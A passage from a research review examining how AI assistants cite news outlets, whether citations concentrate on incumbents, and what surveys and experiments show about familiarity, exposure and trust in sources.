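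Suppose one assistant gives 40 citations to one newspaper and 20 to each of three others. Its Gini index is 0.15. A second assistant gives the same newspapers 36, 18, 18 and 18 citations, and gives one citation each to ten small outlets. The second assistant cites the leading newspaper less and cites more outlets, yet its index is higher, at 0.65, because most pairs of outlets now include one with a single citation. Yang gives this explanation for Perplexity, whose models cited many outlets only once or twice.

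Sample size probably contributes as well. The calculation includes only outlets with at least one citation, so as the sample grows, rarely cited outlets keep being added while the gap between them and the most cited outlets widens. Perplexity's models made almost four times as many news citations as Google's, so their Gini values aren't strictly comparable. The Gini index is also limited because distributions with quite different shapes can have the same value, as *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) notes.

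A developer trying to give small outlets their first citations should not judge the results by the Gini index alone, because it could rise as the effort succeeds. The top outlets' share of citations is a better measure of whether incumbents are gaining.

### What users voted for

About half of the conversations included a vote. Yang analysed the 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. The analysis used a Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as WebGPT's formula but calculates each answer's score from features such as its length and citations.

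Longer answers won more often. Neither the share of citations that were news nor the quality or political leaning of the outlets had a statistically significant effect. The quality scores combined ratings from several assessors, including NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which rate the reliability of news sites.

A small effect could easily have gone unnoticed, because with 1,534 votes the margin of error is at least 2.5 percentage points for a typical difference between two answers (one standard deviation). Users also saw few low-quality outlets. Among news citations with a quality score, the share from high-quality outlets ranged from 89.7% for Perplexity's models to 96.2% for OpenAI's.

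Even so, votes like these would be a poor measure of trust in outlets. If a developer scored each outlet by how often answers citing it won, an outlet that happened to appear in long answers would score high because of their length. And if the model began citing a careless outlet, its answers might not lose enough votes for the developer to notice, so retraining on the votes might not correct the mistake.

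If users' votes hardly depend on which outlets an answer cites, those votes can't create much feedback in favour of particular outlets. But Yang tested quality and political leaning, not fame, so users may still vote for answers that cite familiar outlets.

### Comparing citations with readership

Yang's figures don't show whether AI models concentrate attention more than readers already do. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared AI citations with estimated visits to news sites. The citation counts came from Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, and covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Google's AI Overviews.

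Carragher used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the outlets' percentage shares of citations. It is 10,000 if one outlet gets every citation and close to 0 if many small outlets share them. A long tail of rarely cited outlets has little effect on it. For the two invented assistants above, the index falls from 2,800 to 2,278, in line with the leading newspaper's loss of citations.

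Citations from all five products were concentrated on fewer outlets than readers' visits were. In the median country, the concentration index for citations was 2.08 times the index for visits with Gemini, 1.60 times with Copilot, 1.57 times with AI Overviews, 1.35 times with ChatGPT and 1.23 times with Grok. For every product, citations were more concentrated than visits in at least 51 of 76 countries.

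ChatGPT is near the bottom of this list, although OpenAI's models were the most concentrated in Yang's data. The choice of measure can change which company looks most concentrated, so this difference doesn't show that OpenAI changed its system. When Carragher applied the country-by-country measure to AI Search Arena, OpenAI's model again had the lowest ratio of the three companies, though with very wide margins of error.

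Part of the extra concentration may be unavoidable because, as Carragher points out, AI systems cite few sources by design. Small samples add to it by chance. If an assistant made n independent citations in proportion to visits, and the index for visits was H, the expected index for citations would be

H + (10,000 − H)/n.

With H at 1,000, the expected index would be 1,900 for ten citations and 1,009 for a thousand. The first figure looks like a near doubling even though the assistant has no preference of its own.

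Popularity explains only part of which outlets the products cite. The most-cited outlet was also the most visited in 21 of 76 countries. Two products' rankings of outlets had a median correlation of 0.65, but their shared link with popularity would produce a correlation of only about 0.26, so something else must also make the rankings similar. The higher correlation is compatible with Yang's low similarity scores because those scores depend mostly on the few outlets at the top, whereas a rank correlation gives every outlet the same weight.

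When AI Search Arena users asked in their own country's language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. In seven of the ten countries in a separate test, state-controlled outlets received more citations than their share of traffic would predict, but seven is too few to be statistically significant.

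Carragher also found that citations were more concentrated, relative to visits, in countries where people trust the news less (a correlation of −0.47 across 40 countries). Trust here means trust in the news media in general, not in particular outlets, and Carragher draws no causal conclusion from the correlation.

Products in other languages can also rely on few sources. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that 22,000 citations in the Qwen app went to 975 domains.

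### Brands and online creators

Monaco and colleagues, who tested invented brand names on product pages, also audited live answers. They put 80 Italian shopping questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with and without web search, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

With web search on, brands in the most popular fifth received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand. Popularity correlated significantly with citations in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and sector. The exceptions were sport and travel with both GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

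Web search didn't reduce the advantage of popular brands. With or without it, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers out of 100. One reason may be that models put brand names from their training into their searches. Among the travel brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were already in its first search, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth. A news model that searched for "Reuters ferry strike" instead of "ferry strike" would give Reuters the same advantage. The audit has no independent measure of quality, so it can't rule out that the popular brands were better choices.

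*When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search* (Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat, 2026) studied individual creators who post on X about 44 Web3 enterprises (organisations that build products on blockchains). The researchers asked Grok and Perplexity three questions about each enterprise and used a public leaderboard that ranked its top 100 creators. On average, a top-ten creator's citation share was higher than that of a creator in the bottom half, by 4.3 percentage points with Grok and 4.8 points with Perplexity. When Grok could search only X, the gap rose to 7.2 points.

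The study also found that, among the creators whom the models cited, those with more followers placed higher on the leaderboard. This is limited evidence of a link between follower counts and exposure. The analysis leaves out creators whom the models never cited, so it can't show whether having more followers makes a citation more likely. The numbers are also small, with only 152 matches to ranked creators among Grok's 2,223 sources.

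Alipour and colleagues couldn't measure creators' exposure in ChatGPT or Gemini because the developer interfaces they used for OpenAI's and Google's models returned no sources from X. Perplexity's developer interface didn't either, though its public website did. Many audits use developer interfaces because they are easier to automate, but these audits can miss sources that ordinary users see.

### Votes and visibility on Reddit

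Reddit Answers is a search feature that writes answers from posts and comments on Reddit. It is a useful case because users have already rated those comments by voting them up or down. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) sent it 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 advice communities, asking each question three times in a row.

The posts the system retrieved largely determined its answer. For questions from large communities, two runs produced nearly identical text 90% of the time when they retrieved the same posts, but only once in 8,657 pairs when the posts differed. For smaller communities, the figure with identical posts was 75%. Changing how the model writes would therefore do little to help a source that the search step leaves out.

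Within a discussion, the system favoured comments with high vote scores. The typical selected comment had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its discussion, compared with 45% for the typical unselected comment. An increase of one standard deviation in this ranking multiplied the odds of selection by 2.9, after the researchers accounted for the comment's position, length and age. The system was also more likely to find the post that a question came from, which was certain to be relevant, if that post had a high score.

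This resembles the half of a feedback loop in which public ratings affect what an AI system shows. But the audit can't establish that the software uses the votes, since people may vote for the same helpful comments the software would select anyway. It also doesn't measure whether appearing in an answer brings a comment more votes.

The system favoured prominent comments, but a few posts didn't dominate its answers. The most-reused 1% of posts appeared in only about 5% of answers to questions from large communities. Each discussion has its own most popular comments, so the system can favour those and still draw on thousands of discussions. The same could happen with news if a model cited the best-known outlet on each subject or in each region.

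### Concentration without a loop

None of these audits shows that citations raised anyone's trust or that a developer retrained on the resulting ratings. Feedback can concentrate citations, but citations can also be concentrated from the start, as they were in the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues.

The concentration of citations in a few outlets may also be justified. Reuters and the Associated Press report news that thousands of other outlets republish, so an assistant that cites them may be sending readers closer to the original reporting. Most of the news citations in Yang's data went to outlets with good quality scores.

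Reliability can't fully explain why some outlets are cited much more than others. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models but only 1.5% from Perplexity's, though its reliability is the same in both cases. Many other outlets also have high quality scores, but nearly all of them received less than 1% of OpenAI's news citations. To find out how much of an outlet's lead is deserved, researchers would need to check whether its article was the best available for each question, which a quality score for the whole outlet can't show.

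Citation counts also reveal little about why an outlet is missing. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved. An outlet with no citations may never have appeared in the search results, or the model may have read its article and cited another outlet instead. A developer would have to fix the search index in the first case and the model's choice of sources in the second.

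### What repeated measurement would add

The sources cited in a single audit can reflect chance rather than a lasting preference. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode 32 questions about products and services in Switzerland on about 45 days. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of sources found in both divided by the number found in either. From one day to the next, this overlap averaged between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the topic. For comparison, two lists of five sources with three in common would score 0.43.

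Repeating the questions within a day produced equally low overlap between the citations, from 0.32 to 0.43, so most of the daily change was random. Over the whole period, though, a few domains received most of the citations, and the average Gini index was 0.72.

Citation rates also show real changes over longer periods. *What Drives AI Citations?* followed commercial questions for 90 days and compared pages on the same website. Within a two-week period, about two thirds of the variation in how often models cited these pages was repeatable. Ten weeks later, the share of variation in common with the first period was 14% for OpenAI's model, 29% for Google's and zero for Perplexity's. These figures describe individual pages, so a newspaper's total citations could stay steady while newer articles replace older ones.

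Detecting a gradual rise in a source's citation share requires large samples. If a newspaper has a 10% share in a sample of 400 citations, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a second audit of the same size that found 12% would not be enough to show that the share had risen. With 10,000 citations in each audit, the margin falls to about 0.6 points and a rise to 12% would be clear. The samples would have to be larger still because answers to the same question tend to cite the same sources.

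Researchers could repeat an audit with the same questions and the same measure to see whether incumbents are gaining citation share. They couldn't tell from the audits alone whether feedback was the cause, since a new search index or a new agreement with a publisher could have the same effect. They would also need records of readers' ratings and each retraining, of the kind Pedreschi and colleagues call for. If an outlet's share rose after retraining on those ratings, but not after a comparable retraining without them, feedback would be a much more likely explanation.

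## Surveys: familiarity and trust in news sources

Audits show which outlets AI systems cite, but not what people think of them. The most relevant survey evidence dates from 2018, years before the public had AI assistants that cite sources. Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked whether a platform could use the public's trust ratings to decide which news to show, as Facebook was then planning to do, and reported their results in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*.

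### How well the public rates outlets

Pennycook and Rand ran two surveys in the United States. They recruited 1,010 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 970 through Lucid, which supplies samples that match the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Both surveys covered 60 outlets of three kinds: mainstream media, "hyperpartisan" sites that cover real events in a misleading way, and fake news sites that publish blatantly false stories. Participants said whether they knew each outlet and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

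Democrats and Republicans disagreed about many outlets, but both groups trusted mainstream media far more than the other two kinds. The gap was smaller among Republicans, mostly because they trusted mainstream outlets less. CJR's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019) gives some of the Lucid scores, rescaled to a maximum of 1. Republicans gave CNN 0.34 and Breitbart, a right-wing hyperpartisan site, 0.27. Democrats gave Fox News 0.34 and the left-wing site Crooks and Liars 0.19.

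When Pennycook and Rand weighted the two parties' ratings equally, all but one mainstream outlet scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake site. The public's ratings also correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

A later survey produced almost the same result. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, asked 984 Americans to rate 30 sites each, drawn from a list of 89. They told half of the participants that the results would go to Facebook and could affect which sites its users saw. This made Democrats' and Republicans' ratings slightly more polarised, but the changes cancelled out in the average, which had a correlation of about 0.87 with fact-checkers' ratings in both halves. The correlation was higher for Democrats (0.88 and 0.89) than for Republicans (0.73 and 0.69). According to *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*,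 a meta-analysis of research on how people judge news, trust ratings in Europe also correlate strongly with fact-checkers' ratings.

These correlations are less useful to the developer of an AI assistant than they look, because the researchers chose outlets of very different quality. A crowd could achieve a high correlation just by separating national broadcasters from fake news sites, even if it could not tell a careful newspaper from a slightly careless one. An assistant mostly has to make the second, harder distinction, since in Yang's audit about 90% or more of the news citations with a quality score went to high-quality outlets.

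### Distrust of unknown outlets

Most people in these surveys were rating outlets they did not know. In the survey by Epstein and colleagues, participants recognised a site only 30% of the time. They overwhelmingly distrusted unfamiliar sites, while their ratings of familiar ones covered the whole scale. The researchers conclude that familiarity is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

In their regression results, mainstream sites scored 0.74 points higher than the others on the five-point scale, but only 0.34 points higher after the researchers controlled for familiarity. More than half of the gap was therefore associated with differences in how well people knew the sites. Each standard deviation of familiarity added 0.42 points to a rating. With a recognition rate of 30%, the step from not knowing a site to knowing it is about 2.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.9 points.

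Pennycook and Rand found that ignoring ratings from people who had never heard of an outlet, as Facebook planned to do, made the crowd much worse at separating good outlets from bad ones. Only about 15% of people knew the hyperpartisan sites and 9% knew the fake ones, as CJR reports, and those people trusted the sites much more than everyone else did. Among Republicans, counting only ratings from people who knew the outlets put hyperpartisan sites ahead of mainstream outlets, with averages of 0.45 and 0.40. Democrats still preferred mainstream outlets, by 0.57 to 0.38.

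Epstein and colleagues attribute this to selection. People who tend to believe fake news are much more likely to visit fake news sites, so a rating based only on people who know a site comes largely from its fans. Never having heard of a site is also some evidence against it, because people would probably have heard of a genuine national news organisation.

### The cost to good newcomers

A reader who doesn't recognise an outlet can't tell whether it is fake or just small. In an invented example, suppose people who don't know an outlet always give it 1.5 out of 5:

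| Outlet | Share of people who know it | Average rating from those people | Average rating from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful local weekly | 10% | 4.0 | 1.75 |
| Fake news site | 10% | 3.5 | 1.70 |
| National newspaper | 95% | 3.2 | 3.1 |

If the developer counts everyone's ratings, the national newspaper scores far above the fake site, as it should, but the careful weekly scores almost as low as the fake site. If the developer counts only ratings from people who know each outlet, the weekly comes first, but the fake site scores above the national newspaper.

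David Rand described this trade-off to Nieman Lab (2018), a publication about journalism, after the first of the two surveys. Counting all the ratings keeps out bad sites but also some good ones, while dropping ratings from people who don't know a site lets in both. Which error is worse depends on the product. Users of a social network can post links to any site, so keeping out fake news may be worth the harm to newcomers. An assistant that already cites few bad outlets has less to gain from the public's distrust of unfamiliar names, but the harm to good newcomers is just as great.

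Pennycook and Rand suggested using the scores mainly to penalise the least trusted sites, with little distinction among the rest. A famous outlet would then gain little over a moderately well-known one, but the weekly in the example would still be penalised.

Rand preferred to show people a random sample of an outlet's headlines before they rate it. Epstein and colleagues also suggest having people rate the accuracy of individual articles without knowing the source, then averaging the ratings for each outlet. Neither survey tested these methods, which give raters something to judge besides the outlet's name but are slower and more expensive than an ordinary survey.

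### How exposure could enter the ratings

If people distrust outlets because they don't know them, an assistant could raise an outlet's rating just by making its name familiar. This is an inference from the surveys, which measured familiarity but did not change it.

The average rating of an outlet is

average rating = f × K + (1 − f) × U,

where f is the share of people who know the outlet, K is their average rating and U is the average rating from everyone else. If K and U stay the same, the average rises by K − U for each unit of f. Suppose the assistant's citations increase the share of people who know the weekly from 10% to 40%. If the new readers rate it as highly as the old ones, its average goes from 1.75 to 2.5, although nobody's opinion has changed except through getting to know it.

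The same exposure would also help the fake site. If new visitors rated it as highly as its fans do, its average rating would rise from 1.70 to 2.3. That is unlikely, but even if they rated it only 2, its average would still rise to 1.85.

If one extra point of score led another 20% of people to know an outlet, and knowing it added 0.9 points to a rating, the feedback strength β would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 through familiarity alone. The 20% is invented, but the 0.9 is the estimate from the survey by Epstein and colleagues. An outlet that 95% of people already know could gain at most another 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 points this way, however often the assistant cited it. Familiarity should therefore produce more feedback for a newcomer than for an incumbent, as long as the assistant cites the newcomer at all. This feedback stops once everyone knows the outlet, so a constant β could describe it only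 over a limited range.

In the survey, Epstein and colleagues also found that familiarity was linked to trust slightly more strongly for mainstream sites than for hyperpartisan or fake ones. By the same calculation as before, trust was about 1.05 points higher for a mainstream site that people recognized, and 0.86 points higher for a hyperpartisan or fake one. If exposure caused these differences, becoming known would raise trust in a hyperpartisan or fake site about four-fifths as much as in a mainstream one.

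The link between familiarity and trust may not be an effect of exposure, since trust can also lead to familiarity. Good reporting can also make an outlet better known and more trusted. The estimate of 0.9 points could therefore be much too high for an outlet that people know only from a link in an AI answer. People who recognise a newspaper in a survey may have read it for years, or grown up with parents who read it.

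Being well known doesn't guarantee trust. Rand told Nieman Lab that Breitbart and Infowars were better known than other hyperpartisan sites but not correspondingly more trusted.

### How many people see AI citations

AI answers can only affect an outlet's rating if people see them. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) is a chapter of the Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford that covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets in 2026. The share who had used a chatbot for news in the past week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, though Press Gazette (2026) notes that it isn't rising in the UK or the US. Use was highest in the youngest age group (17%) and lowest in the oldest (5%), and 1% of all respondents called AI their main source of news.

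Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among people who use them and 17% among those who don't. The Reuters Institute found that people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news, so the gap doesn't show that using a chatbot creates trust. *Where Americans get and trust political information* (Shin, 2026) reports even less trust in a US survey of 2,954 people from October 2025. Only 12% trusted political information from chatbots most of the time or more, compared with 37% for traditional media. People who doubt the assistant may also be less inclined to see its citations as endorsements.

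Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But most of the other 96% don't use chatbots for news at all. Among people who use chatbots for news, the figure is 42%, according to GIJN's *'Unsettled Time'* (2026), an article from a network of investigative journalists. The Reuters Institute warns that these self-reported figures may be inaccurate.

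Readers who click through to an article can judge the outlet's work, but those who see only its name in a chatbot's answer become familiar with it without learning how good it is. More than half of chatbot users say they don't click regularly. Those who do often have doubts about the answer, since 44% click to verify the news and 43% to find out more about the source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026).

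A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them how reliable a news source is. The chatbot's answer can directly affect their trust in that source. If the answer is based on earlier trust ratings the model was trained on, readers may end up repeating those ratings back to the developer.

People also encounter AI citations outside chatbots, in search engines. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises the Reuters Institute's Generative AI and News Report 2026, which surveyed people in nine countries. It reports that 57% had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the week before the survey. Many of these answers had nothing to do with news, and Google doesn't show AI Overviews for some searches about breaking stories. The share of people who regularly see an AI system cite a news outlet is therefore probably between 10% and 57%.

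Simon also reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers. The Digital News Report had earlier found 44%, but the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so the difference doesn't show that trust has risen. Reliability doesn't seem to be the main reason people use AI, as 64% said they use it for speed and ease and only 21% because its information is more reliable than other sources'.

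How much any effect on trust would influence a model depends on whom the developer surveys. Suppose citations raise a newspaper's rating by half a point among the 10% of people who use chatbots for news, and have no effect on anyone else. The newspaper's average would rise by only 0.05 points in a survey of the general public, which would be hard to notice. If the developer surveyed only people who use its chatbot for news, who are also the easiest for it to survey, the average would rise by the full half point.

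### From trust in the outlet to trust in the answer

In 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in the UK for the publishers' association AOP about their trust in AI answers and in the outlets those answers cite (Reeves, 2026, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*). Trust in the answer was above 90% among people who completely trusted the cited outlet, about 25% among those who neither trusted nor distrusted it, and about 10% among those who completely distrusted it.

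AOP's members have a commercial interest in this result. Reeves uses it to argue that publishers give AI companies more than they get back, and an AI company that believed its answers depended on famous newspapers would have more reason to pay them. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong. However, the survey shows only a correlation, and part of it may arise because some people are generally more trusting than others.

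Reeves also describes how an outlet affects people's view of the answer, not how a citation affects their trust in the outlet. The relationship is therefore less relevant to the trust link than to preference votes, which may favour answers that cite newspapers people already trust.

The votes that Yang analysed give little support for this, because the quality of the cited outlets had no significant effect on them. Both findings can still be true. Yang didn't measure how much each voter trusted the outlets. Also, a survey question about a source makes people think about it, while someone comparing two long answers may never look at the citations.

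## Experiments on readers: whether exposure changes trust

In surveys, people tend to trust outlets they know, but it takes an experiment to show whether seeing an outlet causes that trust. Several experiments come close to testing this step of the feedback loop. Some changed which outlets people saw, some attached reliability labels to news, and one added citations to a chatbot's answers. Depending on the experiment, people then rated an outlet, the news media in general, a single claim or an AI answer, and a rise in trust in one of these may not carry over to the others.

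### Following a news account for two weeks

Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, came closest to testing whether seeing an outlet raises trust in it. They asked Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany to follow two accounts for two weeks with notifications on, and 3,395 people completed the experiment. About half, chosen at random, followed news accounts (France Info and the news influencer Hugo Décrypte in France, and the newspapers FAZ and SZ in Germany). The rest followed accounts about food, films, music or art. No participant already followed the news accounts.

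Trust in news and journalists rose by 0.13 points more in the news group than in the control group. The paper describes the scale as six-point in one place and seven-point in another, but the effect is small on either. The standardised effect was also 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.18). Trust in the followed outlets rose in both countries too, but the main text doesn't give the size of the increase.

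Some of the increase in trust may reflect learning. The news group improved more at answering a current affairs quiz and at telling true stories from false ones. Altay and colleagues suggest that people had underestimated the quality of the coverage until they saw it. But people may also have come to trust the outlets because they kept seeing the outlets' names on their phones. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it included no unreliable outlet for comparison.

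The exposure was also much stronger than a citation. For two weeks, people received the outlet's own posts under its name. Notifications may have been important, since there were no significant effects among people who followed the accounts but left notifications off. But that group was fairly small, and its members chose to leave them off, so they may have differed in other ways too. An outlet that appears only as a link under an AI answer gets far less attention than one that sends alerts to someone's phone.

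Researchers asked participants to follow the accounts, and some may have taken the request as a recommendation. An AI assistant's citation could have a similar effect. But all four outlets already had large audiences on Instagram, so the result may not apply to small, new outlets.

### A partisan home page

Exposure to one outlet can also change trust in others. *The consequences of online partisan media* (Guess, Barberá and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Americans around the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers asked one randomly chosen group to make Fox News their browser home page and another to use HuffPost, a left-leaning site. The experiment had 1,037 participants, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where one of the researchers works.

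In the experiment reported in *The consequences of online partisan media*, people's news reading changed for at least eight weeks, and they briefly knew more about recent events. Their political opinions hardly changed. But trust in the mainstream media fell in both groups and was still lower up to a year later. The abstract calls the drop "meaningful" but doesn't give its size.

This result concerns the mainstream media as a whole, not Fox News or HuffPost. Citing one outlet might therefore lower the ratings of outlets that the assistant didn't cite. Outlets would then compete for readers' good opinion as well as for the few links in an answer.

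The two field experiments seem to conflict, since following the news raised trust in one and lowered it in the other. The most obvious difference is the kind of outlet. Guess's experiment used partisan sites, which often criticise the rest of the media, while Altay and colleagues chose nonpartisan outlets. The experiments also took place in different countries, more than five years apart. Guess expected the type of outlet to matter. In Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), he suggested that platforms could use similar default settings to promote authoritative, nonpartisan sources, which his experiment had not tested.

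Reading about journalism can also affect how much people trust it. *Restoring trust in truth-seekers* tested opinion pieces that defended the impartiality of journalists and the justice system. Trust in mainstream news was 0.30 points higher among people who received these pieces than in one control group, and 0.24 points higher than in another. An assistant usually cites an outlet without arguing that people should trust it, so the effect of a citation could easily be smaller.

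*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most studies able to identify a causal effect reported a loss of trust. But many of them examined how social media use in general affects trust in other people or in government, so they don't show what happens to a newspaper's trust rating when more people read it.

### Repeated claims and named sources

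Laboratory experiments have mostly tested whether people believe a claim rather than whether they trust its source. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They rate the repeated statements as truer. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which this effect was about half a standard deviation, and another in which a more credible source increased attitude change by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations.

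Nadarevic and colleagues ran four small experiments on how repetition and source credibility combine. The first, with 87 students in Norway, compared 60 statements attributed to experts, to laypeople or to nobody. The later ones added repetition, and two of them used simulated social media posts. Both repetition and a credible source made a statement seem truer, and the effects added up, so repetition helped claims from dubious sources as much as claims from credible ones. People found a statement less believable if they had earlier seen a similar one with a different meaning, whoever the source was.

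An assistant that repeats an outlet's claim in many answers could thus make the claim more believable. Readers might then trust the outlet more for reporting something they now think is true, but this is a guess because these experiments didn't measure trust in the sources.

People may also remember a claim but forget who made it. Nadarevic and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read marketing claims from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources, then judged them again 15 minutes later without the source names. When people no longer remembered that a claim came from an untrustworthy source, they rated it truer than a claim they had never seen. Similarly, a person might remember what an AI answer said about a ferry strike but not which newspaper it cited, so the answer would change what they believe without changing how they rate the newspaper.

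### Reliability labels

A label rating an outlet's reliability is a more explicit endorsement than a citation. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested whether such labels change trust in outlets. They recruited a large sample of American adults in 2020 and randomly encouraged some to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put a green shield next to reliable sources and a red one next to unreliable ones in search results, social feeds and the browser bar. After about three weeks, 3,337 people completed a second survey.

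The labels did not detectably change trust in the media or in individual outlets that NewsGuard rated as reliable. The estimated effects were below 0.05 standard deviations. The experiment could reliably have detected an effect of 0.065 on attitudes like these, so it would almost certainly have detected one as large as Altay and colleagues found.

However, people may rarely have noticed the labels. Before the experiment, the typical participant whose browsing the researchers could track spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. Most of these people also visited no unreliable news sites, so the green shields would mainly have confirmed what they already thought. In an unplanned analysis, people with the least reliable news diets did start reading somewhat more reliable sources. Their average reliability score rose by 5.4% during the experiment and by 8.6% in the two weeks after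 the free labels ended.

Labels can affect judgments of single headlines more strongly. Hoq and colleagues asked 1,000 participants to each rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw no labels, some saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies political bias, some saw those labels reversed, and some saw ChatGPT's assessment of the headline.

The results are more mixed than the study's title, which says that AI signals outrank institutions. On average, the genuine Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy the most, followed closely by ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's labels had a larger effect on whether people would share a headline, and their effect varied less with people's politics.

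ChatGPT's particular verdict seemed to matter more than the averages suggest. Going by the reported statistics, the type of label people saw, if any, accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy ratings. Among people who saw ChatGPT's assessments, whether it called a headline accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate accounted for about 33%. Positive and negative verdicts would partly cancel out in the first figure. The second figure probably overstates ChatGPT's influence, because ChatGPT didn't assign its verdicts at random. Headlines it called accurate may have looked more plausible to begin with.

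An explicit verdict from a chatbot could influence an outlet's rating much more than a link would, but neither of these experiments tested an AI's verdict on a whole outlet.

### Citations in an AI answer

Of these experiments, only one varied the citations in a chatbot's answers. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to at most three sentences. They randomly assigned each person to get answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some people got citations to relevant pages from a Google search, while others got random pages found for earlier participants' questions. After each answer, people rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

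| Citations | Average trust in the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust by 0.37 points, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Trust did not differ significantly between one and five citations. After controlling for demographics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points and that making them random reduced this gain by 0.27, leaving trust about 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

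Each person rated ten answers, but the analysis treats all 3,040 ratings as if they came from different people. One person's ratings are usually similar, so the real margin of error is wider. If differences between people accounted for 30% of the variation, for instance, the margin for the gain from one citation would be about 0.40 points, and the gain of 0.37 could easily be due to chance. The gain from five citations would still be significant, but only just.

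The site showed each citation only as a number in brackets, and readers had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. For the other 90%, the mere presence of a citation seems to have reassured them. They didn't know which source the chatbot had cited, so their extra trust in the answer could not have carried over to an outlet.

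People who looked at the addresses tended to trust the answers less, perhaps because they were already doubtful. Their average trust was 7.55 when they looked at random citations, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Their trust in later answers didn't detectably fall after they saw an irrelevant source, though there were few such cases to compare.

Someone could trust an AI answer more because its text names the BBC, without changing their opinion of the BBC. Researchers have tested several related effects, but no published experiment seems to have measured trust in the cited outlets after people read AI answers.

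### When the cited claim is wrong

No experiment seems to have tested how an outlet's rating changes after an assistant misquotes it, either. Experiments on errors by the sources themselves offer some guidance. Dawson, Bista and Wilson (2025), in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, ran three with a total of 2,951 people. Participants read about a mainstream source, a source opposed to the mainstream and a neutral source, then read that one of these sources had made a serious error in reporting health information. One set of sources was the US Food and Drug Administration, the National Beacon and Hattrick.

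Trust fell in the source that had made the error, but its competitors didn't gain any. In several cases, trust in all of the sources fell. If a developer ranks outlets by trust, an equal fall across all of them doesn't change their order, but a fall in only one moves its competitors up the ranking. Those competitors may then receive more citations even though nobody trusts them more.

A misquoted outlet would suffer a similar loss if readers thought the mistake was its own, and survey evidence suggests that some would blame the outlet. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* reports that 35% of UK adults agree that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. However, agreeing with this in a survey isn't the same as losing trust in a newspaper after seeing a mistake, and the BBC has a stake in the subject because AI assistants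 often use its reporting.

Errors of this kind were common in 2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Nearly half of 3,000 responses misrepresented news content, according to Reuters' *New research shows, AI assistants make widespread errors about news* (2025). Newer models may do better.

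Most of these errors probably do the outlet no harm, because readers don't notice them. If half of all answers misrepresent the news, readers notice one error in 20, and 35% of those who notice blame the outlet, then about 0.9% of answers would lower trust in the outlet they cite. The one-in-20 figure is invented. But unless readers notice a large share of errors, each misquotation that lowers trust would have to lower it a lot to outweigh a small gain in familiarity from the other answers.

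### Ratings that influence later ratings

People's ratings can also depend on what others have already chosen. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate copies of the market, each starting with no downloads, and also showed them how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

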